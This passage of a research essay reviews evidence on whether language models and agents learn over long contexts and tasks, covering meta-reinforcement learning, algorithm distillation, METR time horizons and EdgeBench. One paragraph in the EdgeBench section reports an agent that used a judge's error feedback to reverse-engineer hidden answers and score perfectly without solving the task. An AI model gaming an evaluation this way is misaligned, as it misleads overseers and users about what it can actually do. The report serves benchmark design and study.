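These exponents mean context has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining avoidable uncertainty in the stories and 17% in the Wikipedia articles. Halving that uncertainty takes about 8 times as much context in the stories and 14 times as much in Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia rule held at every length, going from one token of context to 1,000 would remove 84% of the avoidable uncertainty, and going from 1,000 to a million would remove only another 13% of the original amount.

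Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all tokens. A skill that depends on events a million tokens back lowers that average only slightly, so pretraining only weakly reinforces it. Learning grammar, style and facts lowers the average much more, because they improve nearly every prediction.

The same theory also supports the case for scale, because it implies that models trained on more data can use longer contexts. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls in proportion to n⁻ᵝ, with β at about 0.9 in both collections. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than the random noise in the training text, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, where P is the amount of text. The usable context therefore grows in proportion to P^(1/(2β)), so ten times as much text makes it about 3.5 times as long. Cagnetta and colleagues used γ and β to predict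 how fast the loss would fall with more data, and the predictions matched the results from the models they trained.

By this calculation, making the usable context ten times as long takes roughly 60 to 75 times as much text, but there is no built-in limit on how long it can grow. The larger problem is that the experiments covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The researchers say it is an open question whether the theory still applies to trillions of training tokens and windows of 100,000 tokens or more. On Wikipedia, the links already followed a different curve beyond about 32 tokens.

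Averages also don't show the rare tokens for which distant context is decisive, but Cotra's estimates showed that the amount of training needed to learn from such tokens depends on how often they occur. Since γ differs between the two collections, a developer could strengthen the incentive by choosing text in which old events matter more often. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is another way to do this, because the developer decides what to reward.

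### A cost of training on longer contexts

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found that training a model on longer passages, the obvious way to expose it to distant links, can make it worse in other respects. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of old books, each at least 65,536 tokens long. Every run used the same text and the same number of tokens, and only the length of the training window changed.

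Performance on tests of language understanding and multiple-choice knowledge improved with longer windows up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined. Text prediction was best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same for all four model sizes, so using a larger model did not prevent the decline.

The researchers' explanation is that a model with a lot of relevant text in its context can predict well by using that text, so it has less need to store the information in its weights. They prove that a longer context can never increase the minimum amount of information the weights must hold to reach a given level of performance. The proof shows that a model could store less, but it doesn't establish that training will make it do so.

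Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion weights, on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and either none, four or all of them were about the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when a later test supplied documents supporting the correct answer, but worse when it supplied no documents or ones supporting a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction".

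A new employee needs some of the same tendency, since she has to follow her firm's rules even when they contradict her training. The tests after pretraining provided no context beyond the questions, so a lower score means that a model knew less or handled short texts less well, not that it had become worse at learning from long ones. The models were also small by current standards. Still, developers can't assume that a longer training window will let a model learn more in context without losing any of the knowledge it needs to interpret that context.

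### Noticing that a familiar rule has failed

Over months, a learner will also find that some of its early conclusions were wrong. When an observation surprises it, it has to decide whether to ignore the observation, treat it as an exception or look for a different kind of explanation. Li and colleagues built a small artificial task to study this decision.

The learner sees inputs numbered 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1. Normally, every input at or above a threshold is labelled 1, apart from random errors in 8% of the labels. Then several inputs near the top are labelled 0. These could be errors or isolated exceptions, or the real rule could be an interval, with 1s only between a lower and an upper limit. The learner can use a small amount of resources to record exceptions one at a time, or use more to consider intervals too.

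Considering intervals is the better choice when

n × q × H > the difference in price

where n is the number of inputs that the interval rule would predict but the recorded exceptions don't cover, q is the expected loss per round from each of them, and H is the number of rounds left. The same evidence can therefore justify different decisions. A temporary worker with a week left should probably work around an odd result that a permanent employee ought to investigate.

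Small transformers trained on this task learned to decide almost optimally when to consider intervals, but pretrained language models with 7 or 8 billion weights did not. At more than half of the points where paying to consider intervals was optimal, the pretrained models' predictions had already moved towards the labels that an interval would produce. Yet ten of the thirteen models never paid at any of those points. When the prompt stated how much they would gain, most models' decisions depended on that number and only a little on the price or the number of rounds left. Three models that wrote out their reasoning before answering weighed all three factors roughly correctly. When they had to work from the observations alone, only one of them, Qwen3 8B, finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain.

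The results are also a problem for the Bayesian account of pretrained models. With three anomalous inputs, the models' predictions moved only 9% to 43% as far as exact Bayesian inference required. Even a Bayesian learner that initially gave intervals a probability of 0.5% would have moved more than 80% as far. The language models mostly acted as if the threshold had shifted, fitting the new observations with the same kind of rule as before.

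The training data determined how readily the small transformers inferred an interval. After 20,000 further training steps without any intervals, the prior probability of an interval implied by their predictions had fallen from one in four to about one in 25 million. A few hundred steps on the original data restored it. A model may therefore be slow to infer explanations that were rare in its training, and a new job can require many such explanations. However, the task is very simple, and most of the language models were small. A model with 32 billion weights still did not use the observations in its decisions, although it took some account of the price and the rounds left once the prompt stated the gain.

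## Experiments in training models to learn across attempts

Li and colleagues' small transformers had practised deciding when to reconsider a failed rule, which the pretrained language models had not. Developers can give language models similar practice through meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards them for learning from experience. The model attempts one task several times with the record of earlier attempts in its context window, and its reward depends on how it does across all of them. Its weights change only after the attempts are finished.

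The method is older than large language models. In 2016 two research groups, one including Botvinick, described versions of it for recurrent networks. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) belongs to the same line of work. A language model has the advantage of starting its first attempt with a lot of general knowledge.

### Why several attempts reward exploration

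Suppose an agent has to place an order on an unfamiliar website. The standard form works half the time, at random. There is also an unlabelled button, which has a 40% chance of being a shortcut that always works and a 60% chance of never working. An agent with a single attempt should use the form. With three attempts, an agent that always uses the form averages 1.5 successes, while one that tries the button first averages 1.8. The second agent has a 40% chance of three successes, and if the button fails, it can go back to the form and expect one success from the remaining two attempts.

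Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt as separate, so it would teach the agent to use the form. Rewarding the total teaches it to try the button. The usual measure of how well an agent handles this trade-off is regret:

regret after T attempts = T × J* − expected total reward

J* is the average reward per attempt for someone who already knows the task and plays it as well as possible. On the website, such a person would succeed three times if the button works and 1.5 times on average if it doesn't, or 2.1 times overall. The agent that always uses the form therefore has a regret of 0.6, and the one that tries the button has a regret of 0.3. A good learner's regret grows slowly because the learner soon does about as well as someone who knew the task from the start. The agent can't change the best possible total, so training it to maximise its own total also minimises its regret.

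### ORBIT

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3, a family of openly available language models, and called their version ORBIT. They trained the models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack. Each trial consisted of three attempts at the same puzzle, and the reward was the number of successful attempts. They prompted the model to use what it had found out in earlier attempts, but gave no instructions for reflecting on them.

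The researchers then tested the models on two games that were not part of this training. In the maze game, the model sees only the squares next to it and has nine moves to reach the goal. In their version of Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a three-digit code. After each guess, the game reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place.

On the third attempt, the model with 8 billion weights solved 55% of the mazes, compared with 22% without ORBIT. In Mastermind its success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Another copy, trained on the same five games but rewarded for single attempts, solved 45% of the mazes and only 21% of the Mastermind codes. Mastermind gives much the same kind of feedback as Wordle, so if practice with similar puzzles explained the gain, single-attempt training should have helped too.

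The maze results are less clear-cut, since single-attempt training produced about 70% of the improvement and most of the extra exploration. After failing once, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.7 new squares on its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the single-attempt model and 1.6 for the original.

Lin and colleagues also compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Larger models did better mainly on the third attempt and, to a lesser extent, on the second. They gained little on the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse. This pattern would be expected if larger models spent more of the first attempt gathering information. A test of scale should look for this kind of pattern, but three attempts are too few to show where each model stops improving. For each size, the researchers reported the version with the best third-attempt success during training, which probably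 inflates the third-attempt results somewhat.

Averaged over both games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, running with high reasoning effort. A short period of targeted training, 100 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors, had apparently made up for a large difference in scale.

Both games are very small, though. This version of Mastermind has only 120 possible codes, so a player who reasoned perfectly would normally know the answer by the third attempt, after six guesses. The 8-billion-parameter model still failed 41% of the time. In both games, the model only has to discover a fact about one puzzle, such as the code or the layout of the maze. It doesn't have to learn new concepts that build on one another, so the results don't address Byrnes's main doubt.

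### Learning from written reflections

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights wrote a reflection after each failed attempt, describing what had gone wrong and planning the next attempt. Training rewarded each reflection according to how well the next attempt went. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts, compared with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method, which used the same number of attempts in training.

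| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

With ordinary training, the agent improved only slightly when it tried again. In Minesweeper and Webshop, an agent trained across attempts did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but much better by the second.

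The agent did even better when it was given only its reflections, without the full record of earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, success within three attempts rose from 74.4% with both to 80.5% with reflections alone. It was 69.5% with the record alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the reflections gave more concise and focused guidance. This is encouraging for longer horizons, because a short reflection takes up far less of the context window than a full record.

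They also trained an agent on four types of household chore in a text-based simulation and tested it on two other types. It succeeded at 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% after ordinary training, and at 50% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36%. The test chores resemble the training chores more closely than a maze resembles Wordle, so ORBIT is stronger evidence that the skill transfers. *MAGE* (2026), a similar method for games against other agents, uses only the reward from the final attempt, so exploring in earlier attempts doesn't lower the agent's reward.

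### Imitating another system's learning

In the experiments described so far, the model had to make all of its own attempts during training. A model can also learn from records of another system's learning, much as it learns from human writing in pretraining. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, with an experiment similar to the one Byrnes later imagined with Breakout.

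One of their tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent receives its position as input and gets a reward when it reaches an invisible target. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning program from scratch on this task, updating its weights, and recorded all its moves and rewards. They repeated this with different targets, then trained a small transformer on these records to predict each move from the preceding history, which covered several episodes.

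With its weights fixed, the transformer then had to find targets it hadn't encountered in training. It explored until it found them, and in later episodes it went to them almost as directly as possible. It also learned in fewer episodes than the program it had imitated. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, which suggests the record of gradual learning was essential.

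Part of the speed came from how the researchers prepared the data. In one experiment they kept only every tenth episode of each history, so the transformer trained on data in which the teacher seemed to learn ten times as fast. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that removing too many episodes makes the transformer's learning unstable, while removing too few greatly increases the compute required.

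Later work has concentrated on finding better histories. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), calls them the critical design choice. Collecting them can require training thousands of separate programs. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) also warns that the transformer's ability to learn in context may fade as its training continues. Imitation can also reproduce the teacher's flaws, so *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to histories in which the teacher improved steadily. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues) trains the transformer to predict the best action instead of the one a learner had taken.

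### A learning rule or a copied skill?

Critics doubt that the transformer in Dark Room had acquired a general way of learning. The forum post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* points out that the tasks differed only in the position of the target. The transformer could therefore succeed by simply returning to where an earlier episode in the context window had ended with a reward, and wandering around if none had. The post also suggests that the transformer trained on expert play failed because every expert episode ends in success, which gave it no chance to learn what to do after a failure.

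Learning faster than the teacher doesn't settle the question either. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take many tries to find an opponent's weak point in a video game. The spectator may then win almost at once, but only because the friend has shown her how. In Dark Room, the teacher's histories similarly show how to search a grid and return to a target.

Another experiment by Laskin and colleagues is harder to explain as copying. The transformer had to choose among ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines nearly always paid best in training, but the even-numbered ones did in the test. The transformer still learned which to choose almost as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated, so it must have learned to respond to rewards rather than to prefer particular machines. But returning to machines that paid is a very simple learning rule, and following it doesn't show that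 the transformer could discover a strategy missing from its training data.

Byrnes proposed testing this by cutting off the teacher's records well before its performance peaked, training the imitator on what remained, and letting it run. If the imitator had acquired the teacher's learning rule, it should keep improving beyond anything in the records, as the teacher would have. If it had copied skills, it should level off near the best performance it had seen. Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers until the teachers stopped improving, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The teachers' final performance was also slightly better than the transformer's.

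Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, ran an experiment that comes closer. They made a program that had been given the target's location move at random, then gradually reduced the randomness so that its record looked like that of a program learning. In some versions they stopped reducing it when the program was collecting only 40% or 50% of the best possible reward. A transformer trained on these shortened records did much better than the program ever had. In Dark Room it averaged a reward of 14.1, compared with 6.4 for the best play in the data.

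This looks like the result Byrnes asked for, but the transformer could have outperformed its teacher more simply, by learning the most common moves rather than a learning rule. The teacher was a program that played well but had random errors added. The errors went in all directions, while the good moves consistently went towards the target. A real learner halfway through its training is different because there are things it hasn't discovered yet.

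Another result from Zisman and colleagues is less favourable to the idea of a learning rule. In a task where the agent had to find a key and then a door, they limited the program to 15% of the best possible reward. The program then rarely reached the door, and the transformer learned to find the key but not the door. A reinforcement learning program that kept training could eventually have found the door by exploring. This suggests that the transformer depended on seeing each part of the solution, although the researchers say only that it had too few examples to learn from.

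Byrnes's objection doesn't apply in the same way to ORBIT, which has no teacher to copy. Reinforcement learning can reward a strategy that isn't in anyone's records. The equivalent question for ORBIT is whether a model trained with three attempts would keep improving on its fourth, tenth and thirtieth if there were still more to learn from the task.

### From three attempts to thousands

Lin and colleagues limited each trial to three attempts because the whole history had to fit into a context window of 32,768 tokens. This allows about 11,000 tokens per attempt, in games of at most ten moves. At the same rate, a million tokens would hold about 90 attempts, and 1,000 attempts would need 11 million. Replacing the full history with a 200-token reflection on each attempt would reduce this to 200,000. But training on three attempts gives an agent little practice at managing 1,000 reflections.

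Running a system for longer doesn't necessarily make it learn over a longer horizon. Laskin and colleagues tested their transformer for up to 1,000 episodes, but found that a context window of two to four episodes was enough for near-optimal learning in Dark Room. A comment on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* suggests that by the end the transformer was relying on its memory of one or two good episodes rather than accumulating lessons. That memory would be enough to keep performing well as long as the target stayed in the same place.

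Researchers have trained smaller networks with more attempts per trial than in ORBIT. Laskin and colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning as a comparison for their own method, with 10 episodes per trial in Dark Room and similar tasks, and 30 in a simulated water maze, where each trial lasted 1,500 steps (50 per episode). However, each episode in these tasks was a short search for a hidden place.

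Long trials are also slow because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Even with only three attempts per trial, Jiang and colleagues' training took about twice as long as ordinary training, where attempts can run in parallel. If each attempt took one minute, a training run with 100 steps would take 5 hours with three attempts per trial and more than two months with 1,000 attempts per trial, however many machines the developer had. Cotra's year-long samples raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

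Rewards also become harder to trace to their causes. ORBIT gives each trial a single score and compares it with the scores of three other trials on the same puzzle. With three short attempts, a useful early discovery can make a visible difference to that score. Over 1,000 attempts, the effect of one good note would be hard to separate from the effects of thousands of other decisions. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by discounting later rewards. When they judge an attempt, a success on the next attempt counts for 60%, a success two attempts later for 36%, and a success ten attempts later for only 0.6%. Reducing the weight to 90% with each attempt, instead of 60%, worked better in Minesweeper, but a success 100 attempts later would still count for less than 0.003%, so the agent would have almost no reason to prepare for it.

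The greatest difficulty may be finding suitable tasks. Even in the small key-and-door world, which has 6,561 possible tasks, Laskin and colleagues' transformer showed no learning on new tasks after training on 18 or fewer, and it did best after training on 1,212 or more. ORBIT trained on only five games, though with 512 puzzles from each, and its models probably needed less variety because they had already learned a lot about games in pretraining. But after a few attempts at a code or a maze, a model has nothing left to learn. Training over thousands of attempts requires a wide variety of tasks in which new insights keep improving the results.

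Slow progress is also difficult to imitate. When Zisman and colleagues spread the program's apparent improvement over 4,000 or 10,000 episodes instead of 2,000, the transformer learned less well. They suggest the change became too gradual for it to detect, especially within a limited context window. A record of someone learning a job over several years would have the same problem, because a single day would show hardly any improvement.

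### Whether this counts as scale alone

On the strict reading, which asks about pretraining alone, these successes don't count. ORBIT's results are mild evidence that scaling pretraining isn't enough. If it were, a 14-billion-parameter model with a little extra training should not have caught up with GPT-5.2 at learning across attempts. Pretraining still matters, since larger models gained more from the same extra training.

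On the loose reading, ORBIT counts, because it uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, an ordinary transformer and no separate memory. It also rewards several attempts together, which could be seen as a new idea rather than more of an existing one, but this changes only what the model practises. The finished model still learns entirely within its context window.

Algorithm distillation also leaves the finished model's weights fixed, but it needs records from a teacher that can already learn. For small grid tasks, researchers can use programs that update their own weights as teachers. Comparable records of people learning a job over months are hard to find.

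A useful next experiment would train models of several sizes on short trials and test them on much longer ones, using tasks where a model could still learn something at the hundredth attempt. If larger models kept improving well beyond the number of attempts they had trained with, developers might be able to train mostly on short trials. If every model stopped improving at about the number of attempts it had trained with, developers would have to train on longer trials.

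## Measurements of agents on single tasks lasting hours or days

Lin and colleagues' games ended after a few moves, so they left little to learn. Commercial agents work on much larger tasks, such as rewriting a program or analysing a dataset, which may take them hours or days. The best-known measurements of these agents show how large a task they can finish. A few newer measurements track an agent's score while it works, which comes closer to measuring learning.

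### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, in most cases by paying people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's task time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With b at 0.6, it is 70% for tasks a quarter as long as the horizon and 30% for tasks four times as long. These are averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

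By this measure, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could do 12-hour tasks. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made its limit hard to determine. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

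In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are getting better at work relevant to AI research and also harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

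The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research. The same proportional increase in horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

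AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that longer tasks require more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model's horizon look too short. But benchmarks may also overstate horizons on real work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on the company's own research tasks are much shorter and have grown much more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

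### Why a longer horizon is weak evidence of learning

METR grades only the finished work, so its results don't separate what a model learned during the task from the skills it already had. METR says agents usually finish faster than people partly because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and they look things up less. In such cases, knowledge from training has replaced some of the learning a person would do during the task.

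METR's definition of a long task also excludes series of similar short tasks, which are one of the simplest ways to observe learning. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do one each. But a person who did them all would probably get faster, and a test of learning over long spans has to measure that improvement. METR's own example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that succeeds at this must use feedback and retain it for a while, but its time horizon doesn't measure how much it learned or whether it could have kept learning.

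In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even a model with that horizon might learn little as it works.

### People and agents with the same budget

In 2024, METR compared how people and agents improve by recording their scores at several points on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, such as making a program run faster. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

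The result at 32 hours is poor evidence that people keep learning while agents get stuck, although many readers took the crossing curves to show this. The 32 hours were the total for separate attempts. Four experts who each work for eight hours don't build on one another's lessons, and the best of their four results will usually beat a single result even if nobody learns. The experts' improvement within eight hours is more relevant, but part of it came from getting to know an unfamiliar problem that an agent could read in seconds. The agents also used 2024 models, so the budgets at which the curves crossed are out of date.

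METR (2026) made a similar comparison using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, to make training 1% faster. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents from an existing record and looked for the spending level beyond which people would have made more progress for the same money. That level was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. At the estimated human rate, $3,000 buys a speedup of just over 1%. The Decoder, an AI news site, notes that METR put the total human effort at about $250,000 and did not test the newest models.

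METR's graphs show the best result so far, which can make an agent appear to learn when it hasn't. Training times vary slightly by chance, so an agent that keeps measuring equally good programs will occasionally get a lucky time, and the best time never goes back up. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress in this way, but when METR retested their final programs, they were no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real improvements.

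METR explains the agents' early advantage by comparing them to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. Such an agent makes the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, and running it again yields little that the first run missed. On this account, people overtake agents because they can find more kinds of improvement. They might have learned how during the contest or years before it, so overtaking the agents doesn't by itself show that people are better at learning on the job.

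### What EdgeBench measures

The largest study of how agents improve within a task is *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work such as finance and law, formal mathematics, and games. Agents get at least 12 hours for each task. An agent can test its own work any number of times and can also submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The agent's weights stay fixed, so it can learn only through its context window and files.

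ByteDance tested five models, with three 12-hour runs of each model on each task. ByteDance Seed's summary, *EdgeBench* (2026), reports 402 runs per model, which comes to about 24,000 hours for all five. Longer runs and other experiments brought the total to roughly 38,000 hours.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational waves ever detected, and its total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score noticeably. After about four hours, the judge's scores for the separate parts showed that the agent was doing badly on the speed and separation of the two black holes. It concentrated on those and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 within an hour. The part counted for 30% of the total, so the gain added about 7 points.

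An agent can use a judge's feedback to raise its score without learning about the task. While ByteDance was developing the tests, one agent had to predict how a fluid flows around a cylinder. Over more than 400 submissions, it used the judge's error figures to work out the hidden answers and got a perfect score of 1.000. The best solution that used physics scored 0.165. ByteDance revised or removed the tasks where it found such tricks and limited what the feedback could reveal, but it acknowledges that these measures can't prevent all of them.

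### The curve and its three parameters

Individual runs have long plateaus and sudden jumps, but their average rises smoothly. The table shows each model's average best score so far, out of 100, and its score after 2 hours as a share of its score after 12 hours.

| Model | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 10 h | 12 h | Share reached by 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 76% |
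| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 37.4 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 31.0 | 75% |

*EdgeBench* describes these averages with a formula it calls a log-sigmoid:

score after t hours = C / (1 + (m / t)ᵝ)

C is the ceiling that the score approaches, m is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β determines how steeply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. METR's formula has the same mathematical form, but its t is the length of a task, while t here is the time an agent has spent working.

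Fitting the formula to the six scores for Opus 4.8 gives a ceiling of about 54.5, a midpoint of about 48 minutes and a β of about 1.03. With these values, the formula predicts 39.2 points after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12, and the actual scores were 39.0 and 51.3. When β is close to 1, each doubling of the time roughly halves the gap to the ceiling. Opus 4.8 was about 3 points below its ceiling after 12 hours, so it should be about 1.5 below after 24.

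ByteDance reports that the formula explains 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. A figure this high is unsurprising, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging hundreds of runs removes most of the irregularity. Even a straight line on the logarithmic scale had a typical error of only 0.72 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. ByteDance also used the first six and a half hours to predict the rest, with a typical error below 1 point for every model. But there was little change to predict, because the scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12.

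The paper proposes that the curve has this shape because finishing some parts of a task makes others possible. For example, getting a program to run makes it possible to find its bugs. If progress depends on both how much is finished and how much remains, it starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down. The logarithmic scale follows if each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. This explanation describes cumulative learning, but other S-curves fit almost as well, including one for an agent that makes independent attempts and learns nothing between them. ByteDance acknowledges that the data can't rule out these alternatives and that it prefers the log-sigmoid because cumulative learning would explain it.

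### Accumulated experience against fresh starts

In a separate experiment, ByteDance compared learning with luck by running Opus 4.8 on 17 of the tasks for 12 hours each. In one condition, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six independent two-hour attempts, with everything erased between them, and only the best attempt counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1.

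The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come from repeated sampling alone. However, an agent that starts afresh loses its work as well as anything it has learned. If it has spent 90 minutes building a program, it has to build the program again, even if it learned nothing that would help it write a better one. The difference may therefore come at least partly from keeping earlier work rather than from learning.

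How long the agents expected to work may also have affected their scores. METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a day chooses a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week. The score two hours into a long run may therefore not be comparable with the score from a run planned to last two hours.

Another ByteDance experiment provides evidence about where the experience is stored. On 14 tasks, it compared one continuing session with a procedure that started a new session at least every two hours. Each new session had the same files, a progress report from the previous session, and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points with new sessions and 42.6 with one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Results on single tasks varied widely in both directions, so these small differences are little evidence that new sessions help. But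 emptying the context window evidently didn't do much harm as long as the agent kept its files and notes.

This gives some support to the view that notes can carry lessons over longer spans, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the notes and how much from the unfinished work. To separate them, ByteDance could have given one new session the latest version of the work without any record of how it was made, and another the record without the work. If the record alone helped, the agent would have learned something it could reuse. ByteDance also didn't repeat the comparison of continuous work and fresh starts on weaker models, so we don't know whether the benefit of experience grows with scale.

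### More context

ByteDance also ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The larger window's advantage was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If the larger window let the agent accumulate more experience, this advantage should have grown, because the smaller window had to leave out more of the history as the run went on. The larger window helped the agent throughout, but it didn't make the improvement last longer.

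There are several possible reasons. The agent could save important information in files under both conditions, and it may have filled the smaller window well before the two-hour mark. It may also have been unable to use a very long history well. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents on a mixture of tasks, suggests that the accumulated history eventually overwhelms an agent and makes its work unstable. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent with a longer window will keep learning until the window is full.

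The result also affects the comparison between models, because their windows differed. Opus 4.8 mainly ran with a window of 1 million tokens, while the GPT models had 256,000 and the other two had 200,000. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points, less than the gain from the larger window on the 42 tasks, so the order might have been different with equal windows.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

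The claim in *EdgeBench* most relevant to scale is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. An eightfold increase is three doublings, or one about every two and a half months. ByteDance's figure of about three months comes from a trend line through the two leading models at each date.

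Choosing tasks on which models get similar first scores removes some, but not all, of the advantage of prior knowledge. A newer model may already know better methods that become useful only after its first solution fails. Its larger gain would then come partly from what it learned in training.

Another problem is that the two-hour limit fixes elapsed time rather than experience, so a model that generates text faster can make more attempts. Newer GPT models did submit more often, although newer models in other families didn't. A larger proportion of the later models' submissions improved the best score, which is ByteDance's best evidence that more attempts don't fully explain the trend. The later models probably used feedback better, but a model that knew more from the start would also make more successful changes.

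Best-so-far scoring could bias the trend in either direction. It raises a newer model's score when that model makes more attempts, but it can also make an older model's luck look like progress, as it did for GPT-5 in METR's speedrun. In an early version of an *EdgeBench* game task, an agent's best score over 311 submissions was 1,501 while its average was 484. ByteDance now tests such tasks with several hidden random settings, which makes lucky results less common.

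Even a completely accurate trend would not isolate the effect of compute. Developers may change the training data, the amount of reinforcement learning, the model's size and its handling of long contexts between releases, and a trend over release dates combines the effects of all these changes. The harness also differed between models, since ByteDance ran GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and all the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. The trend is therefore compatible with the loose reading of "scale alone", but it can't test the strict one.

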